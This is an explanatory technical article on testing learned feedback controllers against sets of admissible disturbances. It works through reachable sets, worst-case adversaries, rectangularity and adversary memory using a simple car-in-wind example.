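# Testing learned controllers against sets of admissible disturbances

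## What does it mean to model a disturbance as a set?

In engineering, control means steering a system that changes over time, for example to keep a car in its lane or a legged robot upright. The controller is the rule that takes in sensor readings and outputs an action, many times a second. For most of the field's history, engineers derived such rules by hand from a mathematical model of the system. A learned controller is a rule, usually a neural network, produced by training on data or in simulation. Because its designers chose the training procedure rather than the rule itself, they often cannot tell by inspection how it will behave when a gust hits the car or a sensor drifts, so they have to test it.

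Testing the controller by itself would miss most of what matters. Each action changes the next sensor reading, and a small mistake can die out over the following steps or grow. Testers therefore study the closed loop, meaning the controller and the controlled system running together. In discrete time it has the form

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t)).

The state x(t) collects the numbers that describe the system at step t, such as position and speed. The learned controller π takes the action π(x(t)) in that state, and the function f describes how the system moves. The disturbance w(t) contains every input to the loop that the controller does not choose. *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (Yang and Ozay, 2021) uses this form for a common practical case, in which the tester has a decent model f of the vehicle's motion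 but can only query π and observe its outputs.

*Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (Lutter, Belousov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four ways an adversary can disturb the control loop: pushing the state, altering the action, corrupting the observation, or shifting a model parameter. A single symbol, w, can represent all four. For example, if the sensors have an error v, the controller acts on x + v instead of x, and v becomes one more component of w.

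A very small example is enough to show most of the ideas. Suppose that a learned controller, together with the system it runs, yields

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + w(t), with x(0) = 0 and |w(t)| ≤ 1,

and that the system fails when |x| exceeds 4. One can picture x as a car's sideways distance from the middle of its lane and w as the wind. At each step the controller removes a fifth of the deviation, and the wind adds up to one unit in either direction. No real neural network is this tidy, but here a reader can check every claim with pencil and paper. Whether wind of that strength can ever push x past 4 is not obvious at a glance.

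### Verification and falsification

The states with |x| > 4 form the failure region of the example. In general, it is any set of states the tester wants the system to avoid. One aim of testing is falsification, the search for a starting state and a sequence of admissible disturbances w(0), w(1), …, w(T−1) that bring the state into the failure region. The other is verification, a proof that no such starting state and sequence exist. Yang and Ozay define both terms this way.

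A single disturbance sequence that causes a failure is enough to show that a controller violates a safety property, which requires that some bad event never happens. Anyone with the simulator can replay that sequence. Testing a thousand harmless sequences doesn't show that the controller satisfies the property, because an untested one may still cause a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) points out that no concrete counterexample can refute a liveness property, which requires that some good event eventually happens, and that showing a violation takes a formal argument.

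Both definitions lean on the word "admissible", and so far nothing has fixed its meaning.

### Three models of the disturbance

A tester can describe the disturbance in three ways. A fixed adversary is a deterministic rule, w = μ(x), that gives one disturbance for each state x. A stochastic adversary gives a probability distribution for each state, from which the simulator draws w ~ p(·|x). Either of these may also depend on the time step; a replayed wind recording, for example, is a fixed adversary that depends only on time. A set-valued adversary maps each state to an admissible set W(x), which contains all the disturbances the tester allows there. This model requires only that w ∈ W(x) and includes no rule or probability for choosing within the set.

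The table gives an instance of each for the small example. It also shows one step from x = 2, where the controller contributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the motion.

| Model | Instance | Next state from x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed adversary, w = μ(x) | a steady wind, μ(x) = 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Stochastic adversary, w ~ p(·\|x) | uniform on [−1, 1] | random, spread evenly over [0.6, 2.6] |
| Set-valued adversary, w ∈ W(x) | W(x) = [−1, 1] | some point of [0.6, 2.6] |

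The last two rows look alike, and people do confuse them. The uniform distribution is a strong assumption about the wind. Under it, a gust between 0.9 and 1 occurs in 5% of steps, and if the draws are independent, ten such gusts in a row have a probability of about one in ten trillion. A tester who writes W(x) = [−1, 1] specifies only which gusts are admissible, and assumes nothing about how likely each one is or whether successive gusts are independent. Ten gusts of strength 1 in a row are therefore admissible, and the model does not give a probability for that sequence.

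The three models in the table are related, since the set model can include fixed and stochastic adversaries as special cases. In mathematics, a selection is a function that picks one element from each value of a set-valued mapping. Here a selection of W means one particular adversary, fixed or random, whose every choice lies in the admissible set. A fixed adversary μ is a selection of W when μ(x) ∈ W(x) for every x. The steady wind is a selection because 0.5 lies in [−1, 1] in every state. A stochastic adversary is a selection when p(·|x) places all its probability on W(x), as the uniform distribution on [−1, 1] does. A neural network trained to make the controller fail is also a selection, provided that the tester clips its outputs to W(x).

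Some reasonable models of wind are not selections. For example, roughly one draw in 1,200 from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3 falls outside [−1, 1]. Widening the interval doesn't fix this, because a normal distribution puts some probability beyond any bound. The tester can cut off the tails, which makes the model a selection, or accept that the model includes events that the set leaves out.

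The set also admits behaviour that no single rule of the form μ(x) can produce. If the car passes through x = 2 twice, the set-valued model allows a gust from the left one time and from the right the other, whereas a rule that depends only on the state must produce the same gust both times. A result proved for all admissible disturbances therefore applies to every selection, including those that depend on time.

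The example uses the same interval everywhere, but the set W(x) may change with the state, as when crosswind is stronger on a bridge than in a cutting. In *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, Bertsekas (1972) lets the set depend on both the state and the control action, W(x, u), but not on earlier disturbances. Once the tester has fixed a deterministic controller, u = π(x), so the set is again a function of x alone.

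That exclusion matters because one natural way to limit the wind is to cap the sum of the squares of all the gusts over the whole run. Control theorists call this an energy constraint. A strong gust now leaves less energy for later, so the disturbances available at step 10 depend on what happened at steps 0 to 9, and no set W(x) that depends only on the car's position can express the constraint. (A tester can still handle it by including the remaining energy in the state.) Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in a paper on estimating a system's state from noisy measurements, treat both energy constraints and limits that apply separately at each instant, and they call the instantaneous kind more important in practice. The bound |w(t)| ≤ 1 is instantaneous, so it lets the wind blow at full strength forever.

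### Where the idea came from

In the 1960s, the standard treatment of uncertainty in control was probabilistic. Engineers modelled the starting state as a random vector and the disturbances as random processes, then designed the controller to do well on average. The alternative was to assume only bounds on the uncertainty. Carter's 1966 NASA memorandum, *A Worst Disturbance Design Criterion in the Theory of Analytical Control Systems*, uses a class of "admissible disturbances" of limited energy. In the same year, Hans Witsenhausen wrote the MIT report *Minimax Controls of Uncertain Systems*, and Bertsekas and Rhodes credit him with being the first to treat state estimation in terms of sets. Two papers then appeared back to back in a February 1968 journal issue. In *A minimax control problem for sampled linear systems*, Witsenhausen (1968) defined a control law's guaranteed performance as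 its highest cost over all perturbations within the bound. Schweppe (1968), in *Recursive state estimation*, used the phrase "unknown but bounded" in the subtitle, and it remained in use, appearing in the title of Bergstrom's doctoral thesis (1973), *Control of Systems in the Presence of Unknown but Bounded Disturbances*. Schweppe's motivating problem was tracking an evasive target. A probability distribution was probably less appealing there because a pilot trying to evade a tracker has no reason to manoeuvre according to one. The same description also became established in the Soviet Union, and Kurzanskii (1982), in *On Evolution Equations in Estimation Problems for Systems with Uncertainty*, assumes that the engineer knows only a set containing the disturbances.

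*On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) is the paper from this period closest to the testing problem. A target tube is a list of sets, one for each time step, and the task is to find a control law that keeps the state inside the tube whatever disturbances occur. Bertsekas and Rhodes had in mind chemical processes that must avoid a critical region and spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere. They preferred sets because a bound is sometimes easier to obtain than a distribution, and because a tolerance sometimes has to hold with certainty. They wrote that a guarantee requires treating "Nature" as an active adversary who moves after the controller at each step and knows everything that has happened so far. Differential games use the same framing. They are the theory of two players with opposed aims acting on one dynamical system, which Rufus Isaacs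 had set out in *Differential Games* (1965). Bertsekas and Rhodes apply their results to a pursuer and an evader. The evader can guarantee escape from some states, and the pursuer can guarantee capture from others. From the states in between, neither can guarantee anything, because whoever has to declare a move first is at a disadvantage. Worst-case design then ran into trouble, which Rawlings, in lecture slides on the subject, traces to Witsenhausen's 1968 warning that a global solution of a minimax problem need not be a local one, so local search methods can fail. The field revived in the 1980s. Testing avoids part of this difficulty because the controller is already fixed and only the disturbance is left to choose. Yang and Ozay accordingly describe verification and falsification as a one-player game.

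In *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, Aubin and Cellina (1982) replace the differential equation, which assigns one velocity to each state, with a differential inclusion, which assigns a set of possible velocities. They thought this suited economies and living systems, whose full dynamics nobody can write down, and they asked when such a system can remain within given constraints. They also considered reducing an inclusion to an ordinary equation by picking one velocity from each set, but noted that a continuous selection exists only under very restrictive conditions. This rarely matters to testers, because a simulator that runs in discrete steps does not need continuity. *Viability and Capturability* (Aubin, 2011) makes a distinction that is more useful to them, between two sets of starting states. The viability kernel contains the states from which at least one evolution satisfies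 the constraints forever, and the invariance kernel contains those from which every evolution does. The viability kernel is appropriate when whoever chooses among the evolutions is trying to satisfy the constraints. The invariance kernel is appropriate for disturbances such as wind, which can't be relied on to help, and for parameters that no one controls and that show no statistical regularity, which Aubin calls "tyches". *Robust Control of Set-Valued Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems* (Baras and Patel, 1998) combines sets and games in discrete time, with the controller as one player and the set-valued system as the other.

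### The notation of probabilistic testing

Much of the current literature on testing uses different symbols. Corso and colleagues write s for the state and x for the disturbance, so their p(x | s) is p(w | x) in the notation used here. Their adversary also combines the models above. It may pick any disturbance from a space X, as a set-valued adversary may, but each choice has a probability density that models how likely it is in the real environment. Engineers build that density from expert knowledge or learn it from data.

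The survey then defines three tasks, which can be restated in terms of disturbances. Falsification is the search for any disturbance sequence that leads to failure. Most-likely failure analysis is the search for the failing sequence with the highest density, and failure probability estimation is the estimation of how often failures occur when disturbances are drawn from that density. The definition of falsification does not use the density. Replacing the density with another that covers the same disturbances therefore leaves every counterexample valid, though it may greatly change the ranking of failures and the failure probability.

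Verification, which Corso and colleagues define as proving that a system is safe under all disturbances, does not use the density either. They leave it out of their survey because methods that consider every possible execution often have difficulty scaling to large problems. They describe a more modest standard, under which testers deem a system safe if adequate exploration has found no failure or if the estimated failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. For the car in the wind, a tester could meet that standard by running many simulations under the uniform distribution without a failure. Verification would require proving that the car is safe under every sequence of gusts in [−1, 1], including those the simulator would almost never draw.

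## Why can a set support a stronger guarantee than a single adversary?

A tester who simulates the car against one adversary μ learns whether it stays in its lane when the wind follows that rule. A verified result for the set W guarantees that x(t) lies outside the failure region at every step t up to the end of the run, for all disturbance sequences with w(t) ∈ W(x(t)). *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) states its goal in this form for controllers that act on an estimate of the state, with one "for all" covering errors in the estimate and another covering outside disturbances.

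A guarantee that holds for every disturbance sequence in a set holds for each one, but a guarantee for one sequence may not hold for the others. Nobody can test every sequence individually, because the interval [−1, 1] contains infinitely many gusts. It is also unclear what the set adds if a single adversary can do all the damage that the set permits.

### Every selection stays inside the reachable sets

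The way to handle infinitely many sequences is to follow sets of states instead of single states. Let R(0) be the set of starting states, and define

R(t+1) = { f(x, π(x), w) : x ∈ R(t), w ∈ W(x) }.

The reachable set R(t) contains every state that the closed loop can be in at step t under some admissible disturbance. In the car example, R(0) = {0} and R(1) = [−1, 1]. The next set is R(2) = [−1.8, 1.8], because 0.8 × 1 + 1 = 1.8. For every t, R(t) = [−r(t), r(t)], where r(t) = 5(1 − 0.8^t).

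In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) build the same recursion into their definition of a system with a neural network controller. They define a trajectory as a sequence of sets, and the system avoids danger if no set contains any of the unsafe states for its step. They also require that, for every starting state, there is one step at which the whole reachable set lies in the goal region. This is stricter than allowing different disturbance sequences to reach the goal at different steps.

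No selection of W can take the state outside the sets R(t), which we can show by induction. The run starts in R(0). Suppose that x(t) lies in R(t) and the adversary picks w(t). The adversary may remember the whole run, use a clock, toss a coin or have access to every weight of the neural network, but w(t) must lie in W(x(t)) because the adversary is a selection of W. So x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t)) is one of the points that make up R(t+1), and therefore x(t) ∈ R(t) at every step. If the adversary is random, the argument applies to each outcome of the coin tosses separately, so the state stays inside with probability one.

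If no R(t) touches the failure region, then, every selection is safe, including ones that nobody has thought of.

The reachable sets also contain nothing superfluous. Each point of R(t+1) comes from some x in R(t) and some admissible w, that x comes from a point of R(t−1), and so on back to the start. Read forwards, this chain is an admissible disturbance sequence that ends at the chosen point. (For neural networks, the computed sets are usually over-approximations, which may include points that no disturbance can reach. The coverage proof still holds for them, but a point in the failure region no longer proves that a failure is possible.)

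### Smaller sets and other adversaries

Suppose a second set-valued adversary W′ satisfies W′(x) ⊆ W(x) in every state x. By the same induction, its reachable sets lie inside those of W, so a controller that is safe for W is also safe for W′. A fixed adversary μ is the extreme case, in which W′(x) contains only μ(x).

If the gusts in the example have strength at most b, the right edge of the reachable set is 5b(1 − 0.8^t). For b = 0.8 this approaches 4 but never passes it, so the car is safe for every b up to 0.8, however long the run. The guarantee does not cover larger b, and at b = 0.81 the wind can push the car past 4 at step 20.

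Lin and colleagues varied the set in a similar way for an aircraft taxiing along a runway, where a neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images. The admissible errors were those within bounds that covered a chosen share of the errors observed on test images. As they raised the share, fewer starting states remained safe. The intended starting state was verifiably safe up to a share of 0.9968, and that result covers every smaller share without further computation. At 0.997 the same controller was unsafe.

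Neither of two different fixed adversaries contains the other, so passing against one doesn't show that a controller would pass against the other. In the example, a controller that passes against a wind alternating between +1 and −1 could still fail against a constant wind of +1.

| Step | Alternating push | Constant push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 2.44 |
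| 4 | −0.33 | 2.95 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 3.36 |
| 6 | −0.41 | 3.69 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 3.95 |
| 8 | −0.46 | 4.16 |

The alternating wind and the constant wind both blow at full strength at every step, and both are selections of W(x) = [−1, 1]. The alternating wind never takes the car further than 1 from the middle of the lane, because each push undoes the one before. A tester who used only that wind would see no failure, however long the test ran. The constant wind takes the car past 4 at step 8.

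Surviving the alternating push is no evidence that a controller can handle the whole set, because good and bad controllers all survive it. To see this, replace the factor 0.8 by a number a between 0 and 1, where a smaller a means a controller that corrects more at each step. Against the alternating push, the car stays within 1 of the middle for every such a, including a = 1, where the controller corrects nothing. Against the whole set, the reachable states extend towards 1/(1 − a), so only controllers with a ≤ 0.75 keep the car within 4 forever.

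A learned adversary's success can depend just as much on which defence it faces. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested 432 trained attackers against six defences and found that attacker settings that worked well against one defence often failed against others.

The table stops at step 8, but the set also gives a result for unlimited time. If |x| ≤ 5, then the next state satisfies |0.8x + w| ≤ 4 + 1 = 5. The interval [−5, 5] is therefore a robust invariant set, meaning that once the car is inside it, no infinite sequence of admissible gusts can push it out. The car can still leave its lane, which ends at 4, but the same result would prove safety on a road that extends 5 on each side.

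The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) gives a test of this kind for neural controllers, using a function V that acts like an energy. Suppose each step removes at least a fraction κ of V and the disturbance adds at most v. Within the region where these bounds hold, a run that starts with V ≤ ρ keeps V ≤ ρ if v/κ ≤ ρ. For the car, V = |x|, κ = 0.2 and v = 1, so the smallest ρ that works is 5, as before.

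### Can one adversary do as much damage as the whole set?

The constant push's column in the table lists the right edges r(1), r(2), … of the reachable sets, so no admissible wind can take the car further at any step. This one very simple adversary therefore does as much damage as any wind in the set can, as is generally the case when the controller is fixed.

If the question is only whether a failure can happen, one fixed adversary is enough. When some R(t) contains a failure state, the chain back to the start gives a disturbance sequence that leads there, and the adversary can replay it. This adversary depends on time, but Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* how to remove that dependence when there are finitely many states and the dynamics are deterministic. They score a pair of randomized policies, one for the controller and one for the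 adversary, by the most dangerous state on any trajectory the pair could produce, and they prove that some deterministic pair gets the same score. The proof takes the path to that most dangerous state and, wherever the path visits a state twice, cuts out everything between the two visits. The remaining path still obeys the dynamics and visits each state at most once, so a rule that depends only on the state can produce it.

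If the controller is already deterministic, cutting the path simplifies the adversary without changing the controller. The set allows different disturbances on two visits to the same state, but this freedom therefore doesn't help cause a failure.

Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a run, also finds the rule. Let the safety margin be 4 − |x|, which is negative once the car has left its lane, and let V_k(x) be the smallest margin that any admissible wind can force within k steps from x. Then V_0(x) = 4 − |x|, and

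V_{k+1}(x) = min{ 4 − |x|, min over w ∈ W(x) of V_k(0.8x + w) }.

The car's margin is smallest either now or later, and in the second case the worst push is the one that leads to the smallest later margin. For |x| ≤ 5, the solution is V_k(x) = 0.8^k (5 − |x|) − 1. From the middle of the lane, this gives 0.05 for seven steps and −0.16 for eight, which matches the table. The worst push is always the strongest one away from the middle, so the worst adversary is μ(x) = 1 for x ≥ 0 and μ(x) = −1 for x < 0.

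*Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the recursion for runs without a time limit. It defines a controller's robust invariant set as the states where the resulting value is at least zero. This set is the whole lane, [−4, 4], for gusts up to 0.8, but it is empty for gusts up to 1 because a constant push eventually drives the car out from anywhere in the lane.

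Randomising does not help the adversary. If it tosses a coin to choose between two pushes, the expected margin is the average of the two margins, which is never below the smaller one. Always choosing the push with the smaller margin therefore does at least as much damage. Applying the same argument backwards from the last step replaces every coin toss with a deterministic choice.

This reasoning also applies to systems that are themselves random. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a robust MDP, the modeller knows only a set that contains these probabilities, and an adversary picks from it. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) evaluates a fixed policy (controller) by making the adversary the decision-maker in a new MDP. The states stay the same, an action is a choice of transition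 probabilities from the set for the current state, and the reward changes sign. Because the new MDP is an ordinary one, by standard theory it has an optimal adversary that is deterministic, depends only on the current state and is the worst for every starting state. Grand-Clément also shows that an adversary that remembers the whole run and changes the probabilities over time can't lower the return further. Adding all mixtures of the set's members doesn't lower it either, because each step of the calculation minimises a linear function.

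Sensor errors fit the same pattern. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) lets the adversary replace the observed state s with any state in a set B(s), and computes the value of a fixed policy under the strongest such adversary. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a similar calculation for disturbed actions, evaluating a policy against its worst adversary without training an adversary.

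### When the equivalence holds

The coverage proof needs fewer assumptions than the claim that a single memoryless adversary matches the whole set. It requires only that the actual disturbances lie in W(x) and that f and π describe the real system. If the controller acts at random, R(t+1) must include the results of every action it might take.

The controller has to be fixed before the search for the worst case begins. Zhang and colleagues show that when a designer is still choosing the policy, a random policy can beat every deterministic one under observation errors, and sometimes no policy is best in all states. In their three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an adversary gets no reward once the adversary misreports the state, while a policy that acts at random still gets some. A tester does not face this problem because the policy is already fixed.

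The adversary's rule must also be able to use the full state. Many neural controllers carry an internal memory from one step to the next, and for these x must include that memory along with position and speed. An adversary that sees only the position may do better by remembering earlier steps.

The disturbances admissible in one state must not depend on earlier choices. This condition is called rectangularity in the literature on robust MDPs, and an energy constraint on the gusts violates it. If the controller chooses its actions randomly, it also matters whether the adversary moves before or after the action is drawn.

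Finally, a worst case has to exist. If the admissible gusts are those strictly below 1, the car can get arbitrarily close to 4.16 at step 8 but never reach it. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) addresses this for continuous states and a finite number of steps, where nature picks probability distributions from a set. Against a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, nature has an optimal reply that also depends only on the current state if the sets are closed in a suitable sense. Otherwise it has replies that come arbitrarily close to optimal. The difference rarely matters for a yes-or-no safety result. In this example, a constant push of 0.99 already takes the car to 4.12.

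### Knowing the worst case without having found it

Under these conditions the set is no more harmful than the best single adversary. A tester who knows which adversary is the worst can simulate it alone and get the same verdict as from the whole set. However, proving that the constant push is the worst wind requires showing that no other admissible wind takes the car further, which is a claim about the whole set. This is easy for the car because 0.8x + w increases with both x and w, but there is usually no such simple argument for a neural network controller.

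The existence of a worst adversary also doesn't mean that the tester can find it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses the same reduction to an MDP but puts "optimal" in quotation marks for the adversary it trains, because a neural network only approximates the solution. Small errors can grow. If the computed values are off by at most ε, Grand-Clément's bound guarantees only that the adversary derived from them is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the worst case, where γ is the discount factor per time step. For γ = 0.99, that is 198ε.

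Lin and colleagues show that random simulation can miss unsafe states even after its results settle. Their rover drives between obstacles in the dark, so its estimate of its own position gets worse with time. For a conventional controller, which they also trained a neural network to imitate, they simulated 10,000 runs from each state on a grid, drawing the estimation errors uniformly from the admissible range. The map of unsafe states settled after about a tenth of the runs, so more runs of the same kind would probably have changed little. But the map missed many unsafe states that dynamic programming over the whole set identified. The dynamic programming also produced error sequences that lead to a collision. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) motivates certified bounds by the repeated game between attackers and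 defenders. A defence that has withstood every known attack can still fail against the next one, whereas a certified bound already accounts for that attack.

The worst adversary also depends on what the tester measures. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) constructs two optimal adversaries against the same fixed policy, one for the reward and one for the safety cost. In the car example, suppose that passengers mind how far the car jumps sideways in a single step. The constant push, which is the worst wind for leaving the lane, never causes a jump larger than 1. The alternating push, which looked harmless, causes a jump of 1.2 at its second step, and a long push to the right followed by one to the left causes a jump of nearly 2. A tester who had kept only the worst adversary for lane-keeping would have to start a new search. With the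 set, the tester can use the invariant interval to bound the jump. The jump is w − 0.2x, which cannot exceed 2 in size because |x| ≤ 5 and |w| ≤ 1.

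## What does each disturbance model assume?

A fixed or stochastic adversary assumes more about the disturbance than the admissible set W(x) does. Testers often make these extra assumptions without noticing, for example by writing a simulator that draws each gust independently. The table compares four models. In the last one, the adversary picks a probability distribution from a set P(x), and the disturbance is sampled from that distribution.

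| | Fixed, w = μ(x) | Stochastic, w ~ p(·\|x) | Set-valued, w ∈ W(x) | Set of distributions, p ∈ P(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | one disturbance per state | wherever p puts probability | all of W(x) | wherever any member of P(x) puts probability |
| Likelihood | certain | stated exactly | not stated | stated as a range |
| Dependence over time | only through the state | only through the state | any | any, in the choice of p |
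| Memory | none | none | unlimited | unlimited unless the tester restricts it |
| What the adversary sees | the state | the state | everything so far, including the action | the state, and the action if the tester allows it |
| Who moves first | no matter, w ignores the action | no matter, w ignores the action | the controller | the tester has to say |

The row on dependence over time is easy to get wrong for wind. A controller that acts fifty times a second meets the same gust for many steps. If the simulator draws a new gust from p(·|x) at each step, the gusts largely cancel out. One remedy is to include the current wind strength in x, so that the next draw can depend on it.

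### When the order of moves matters

At each step, the controller picks an action u and the adversary picks a disturbance w. The disturbance model must specify whether w may depend on u. This makes no difference for a deterministic controller if the adversary knows the state x and the rule π, because it can compute u = π(x) in advance.

A randomised controller can do worse when the adversary sees its action before choosing the disturbance. Suppose the action u and the disturbance w are each −1 or +1, and the controller's loss is |u + w|. An adversary that sees u can set w = u, so the loss is always 2. If the adversary must choose w before a fair coin decides u, the loss is 0 or 2 with equal probability and averages 1. A deterministic controller's loss is 2 in either order, because the adversary can predict its action.

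The order affects only averages and probabilities. A cost of 2 can occur in either order, since the coin may match w. A verified result that allows for every action the controller might draw therefore needs no assumption about the order, but an estimated average cost or failure probability does.

Whether the disturbance should be chosen before or after the controller acts depends on where the disturbance comes from. A gust does not depend on the steering command issued in the same fiftieth of a second, but a motor's error may well depend on the torque the controller has just requested. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from stock control. A shop orders goods each day, and the next day's stock depends on the order and on demand. An adversary that sees the order before choosing demand can make demand low when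 the order is large and high when it is small. Customers who don't know the order can't coordinate their demand this way, so a model that allows it exaggerates the worst case.

### Rectangularity

A disturbance model is rectangular if the adversary's choice in one situation doesn't limit its choices elsewhere. The model is s-rectangular if the adversary can choose independently at each state, and sa-rectangular, a stronger condition, if it can choose independently at each state-action pair. The set of possible rules is then a product P₁ × P₂ × …, with one factor for each state or each pair.

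The set-valued adversary W(x) is rectangular by construction, since a gust of −1 on a bridge does not limit the gusts in a cutting. A model with an unknown payload is not rectangular, because the mass the adversary picks at one speed must also apply at every other speed. Grand-Clément offers two checks for rectangularity. The first is that no unknown parameter appears in the transitions out of more than one state. The second is that combining the behaviour of one member of the set in some states with that of another member in the rest always gives a member of the set.

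Rectangularity over state-action pairs is closely tied to the order of moves. An sa-rectangular adversary chooses as if it had seen the action, while an s-rectangular one must fix its response to every possible action beforehand. A three-state example from Wang and colleagues shows the difference. From a starting state, the controller takes one of two roads, one leading to a good state worth +1 and the other to a bad state worth −1, and the system then returns to the start. The adversary decides which road is the good one. A controller that tosses a fair coin averages 0 per visit. If the adversary can instead choose separately for each road, it makes both bad, and the controller gets −1 every time.

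Rectangularity also allows dynamic programming to find the worst case one state at a time. Without it, even evaluating a fixed controller can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. Grand-Clément shows this by expressing a well-known problem as such an evaluation. The problem is to decide whether a network contains a round trip that visits every node exactly once. The nodes are the states, and the controller, which has only one action, earns 1 whenever the system is at the starting node. The adversary chooses transition probabilities along the links to delay each return, but the probabilities into each node must sum to 1, which ties the states together. With n nodes and discount factor γ, the adversary can reduce the total discounted reward to 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if the round trip exists. Without the rule on incoming probabilities, the adversary can choose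 each node's outgoing link separately, and dynamic programming works again.

### How much the adversary remembers

Wang and colleagues classify adversaries by memory. A history-dependent adversary may use all earlier states and actions. A Markov adversary uses only the current state and the time step, and a time-homogeneous adversary must also apply the same rule at every step. Each class contains the next, so reducing the adversary's memory cannot make the worst case more severe.

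If the disturbance set is rectangular and a fixed controller acts only on the current state, a deterministic adversary that uses the same rule at every step can attain the worst discounted return over an unlimited run. Letting the adversary randomize or change its rule over time therefore doesn't make that return any worse.

Without rectangularity, memory can help the adversary even against such a controller. In an example from Grand-Clément, there are two states, and the controller earns 1 whenever the state stays the same. At each step the adversary picks a destination, or a mixture of the two, and the same choice must apply in both states. If it makes the same choice forever, the system sometimes stays put and the controller earns something. If it alternates between the destinations, the system moves at every step and the controller earns nothing. A memoryless rule that always sends the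 system to the other state would do equally well, but the set excludes it because it needs a different destination for each state. An adversary that may change its choice after seeing each new state is not bound by this restriction, and the model then behaves as if it used the smallest s-rectangular set containing the original one.

The classes also give different results when the controller has a memory. In the example with two roads, suppose that one road is good for the whole run. The controller tries a road at random, stays with it if it was good, and otherwise switches permanently to the other. The first visit gives an average reward of 0 and every later one gives +1. With rewards arriving every second step, the discounted total is γ³/(1 − γ²), or about 3.8 for γ = 0.9. If the adversary can use a clock, it can make one road good on the first visit and the other good on all later visits.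 The controller then chooses the bad road every time after the first, and its total is about −3.8, although a tester who assumed a time-homogeneous adversary would have rated it highly.

The gap closes if x includes the controller's memory, because an adversary without a clock can then tell the first visit from later ones. Letting the adversary read that memory is a sensible precaution when the disturbance comes from a human opponent, but it is unrealistic when the disturbance is road friction.

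Wang and colleagues look for the best controller of each kind across 36 combinations of controller and adversary. In 31 of them, one dynamic programming equation gives the correct worst-case value. In the other five, the controller has a longer memory than the adversary and can exploit it. All nine pairings of memory agree if the adversary's set is sa-rectangular. They also agree if the controller may randomise and the adversary's set is closed and convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. With mixtures allowed, the adversary can make each road good half the time, so what the controller learned on one visit is useless on the next.

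Even a deterministic controller can be unpredictable to a Markov adversary if it has memory. In a variant of the example, the system first passes through one of two states at random. The controller can store which state occurred and use it like a coin toss to choose a road. The adversary can't predict that choice because it keeps no record of earlier states.

Wang and colleagues recommend a time-homogeneous adversary for a fixed mismatch between simulator and reality, and a Markov adversary for conditions that drift, such as demand that changes from day to day. They recommend a history-dependent adversary when the state leaves out something important or when others respond to what the controller did earlier. Their example is a bidding program trained in one type of advertising auction and deployed in another, where competitors adjust to its past bids. For a car, a wrongly measured mass would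 belong to the time-homogeneous class, the weather to the Markov class, and drivers who react to the car's behavior over the last few seconds to the history-dependent class.

### Sets of distributions

Testers often know roughly how often a disturbance occurs but not its distribution. Suppose that at each step the wind either gives the car a full push to the right (w = 1) or is calm (w = 0), with the probability of a push between 0.1 and 0.3. Eight pushes in a row take the car from the middle of the lane past 4, and no other sequence does so by step 8. Omitting just the first push, which has the least effect by then, leaves the car at 3.95.

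The tester can report only that a failure is possible when using the plain set {0, 1}. Given the range of probabilities, the tester can also report that the probability of failure by step 8 is between 0.1⁸ (one in a hundred million) and 0.3⁸ (about 0.00007).

Multiplying the eight probabilities is valid only if the range holds at each step regardless of what happened before. The pushes need not be independent. The bound still holds if the adversary raises the probability to 0.3 after a push and lowers it to 0.1 after a calm step. But if the tester knows only that pushes occur in 30% of all steps, a single storm could cause all eight, and the probability of eight in a row could be as high as 0.3. That is more than four thousand times the earlier bound, even though summaries of the data would look much the same in both cases.

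A modeller can also treat the push probability itself as random. Grand-Clément shows that only its mean matters if a new value is drawn at every step and the controller doesn't observe it. Drawing uniformly from [0.1, 0.3] at each step is then equivalent to using a constant 0.2, and eight pushes in a row have probability 0.2⁸, about 0.0000026. If the value is instead drawn once and kept for the whole run, runs with a high push probability contribute most of the failures, and the probability of eight pushes in a row rises to about 0.000011, roughly four times as high.

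### Combining a set with a distribution

Real systems usually have some disturbances with a well-understood distribution and others for which the engineer has only bounds. *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Badings and Abate, 2025) puts both into one model. At each step an adversary picks v from a set V, and the next state is then drawn from a distribution that depends on the current state, the action and v. A guarantee in this model is a lower bound on the probability of success that holds for every way of picking v.

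The method replaces the continuous system with a finite one and finds a controller there. For that controller to work on the real system, every action in the finite model needs a corresponding real action. For every disturbance v that could affect the real system under that action, some v in the finite model must lead to a matching distribution over next states. The real action therefore has to be chosen without knowing v, as in a game where the disturbance moves second. If the match holds everywhere, the real system succeeds with at least the probability computed for the finite model.

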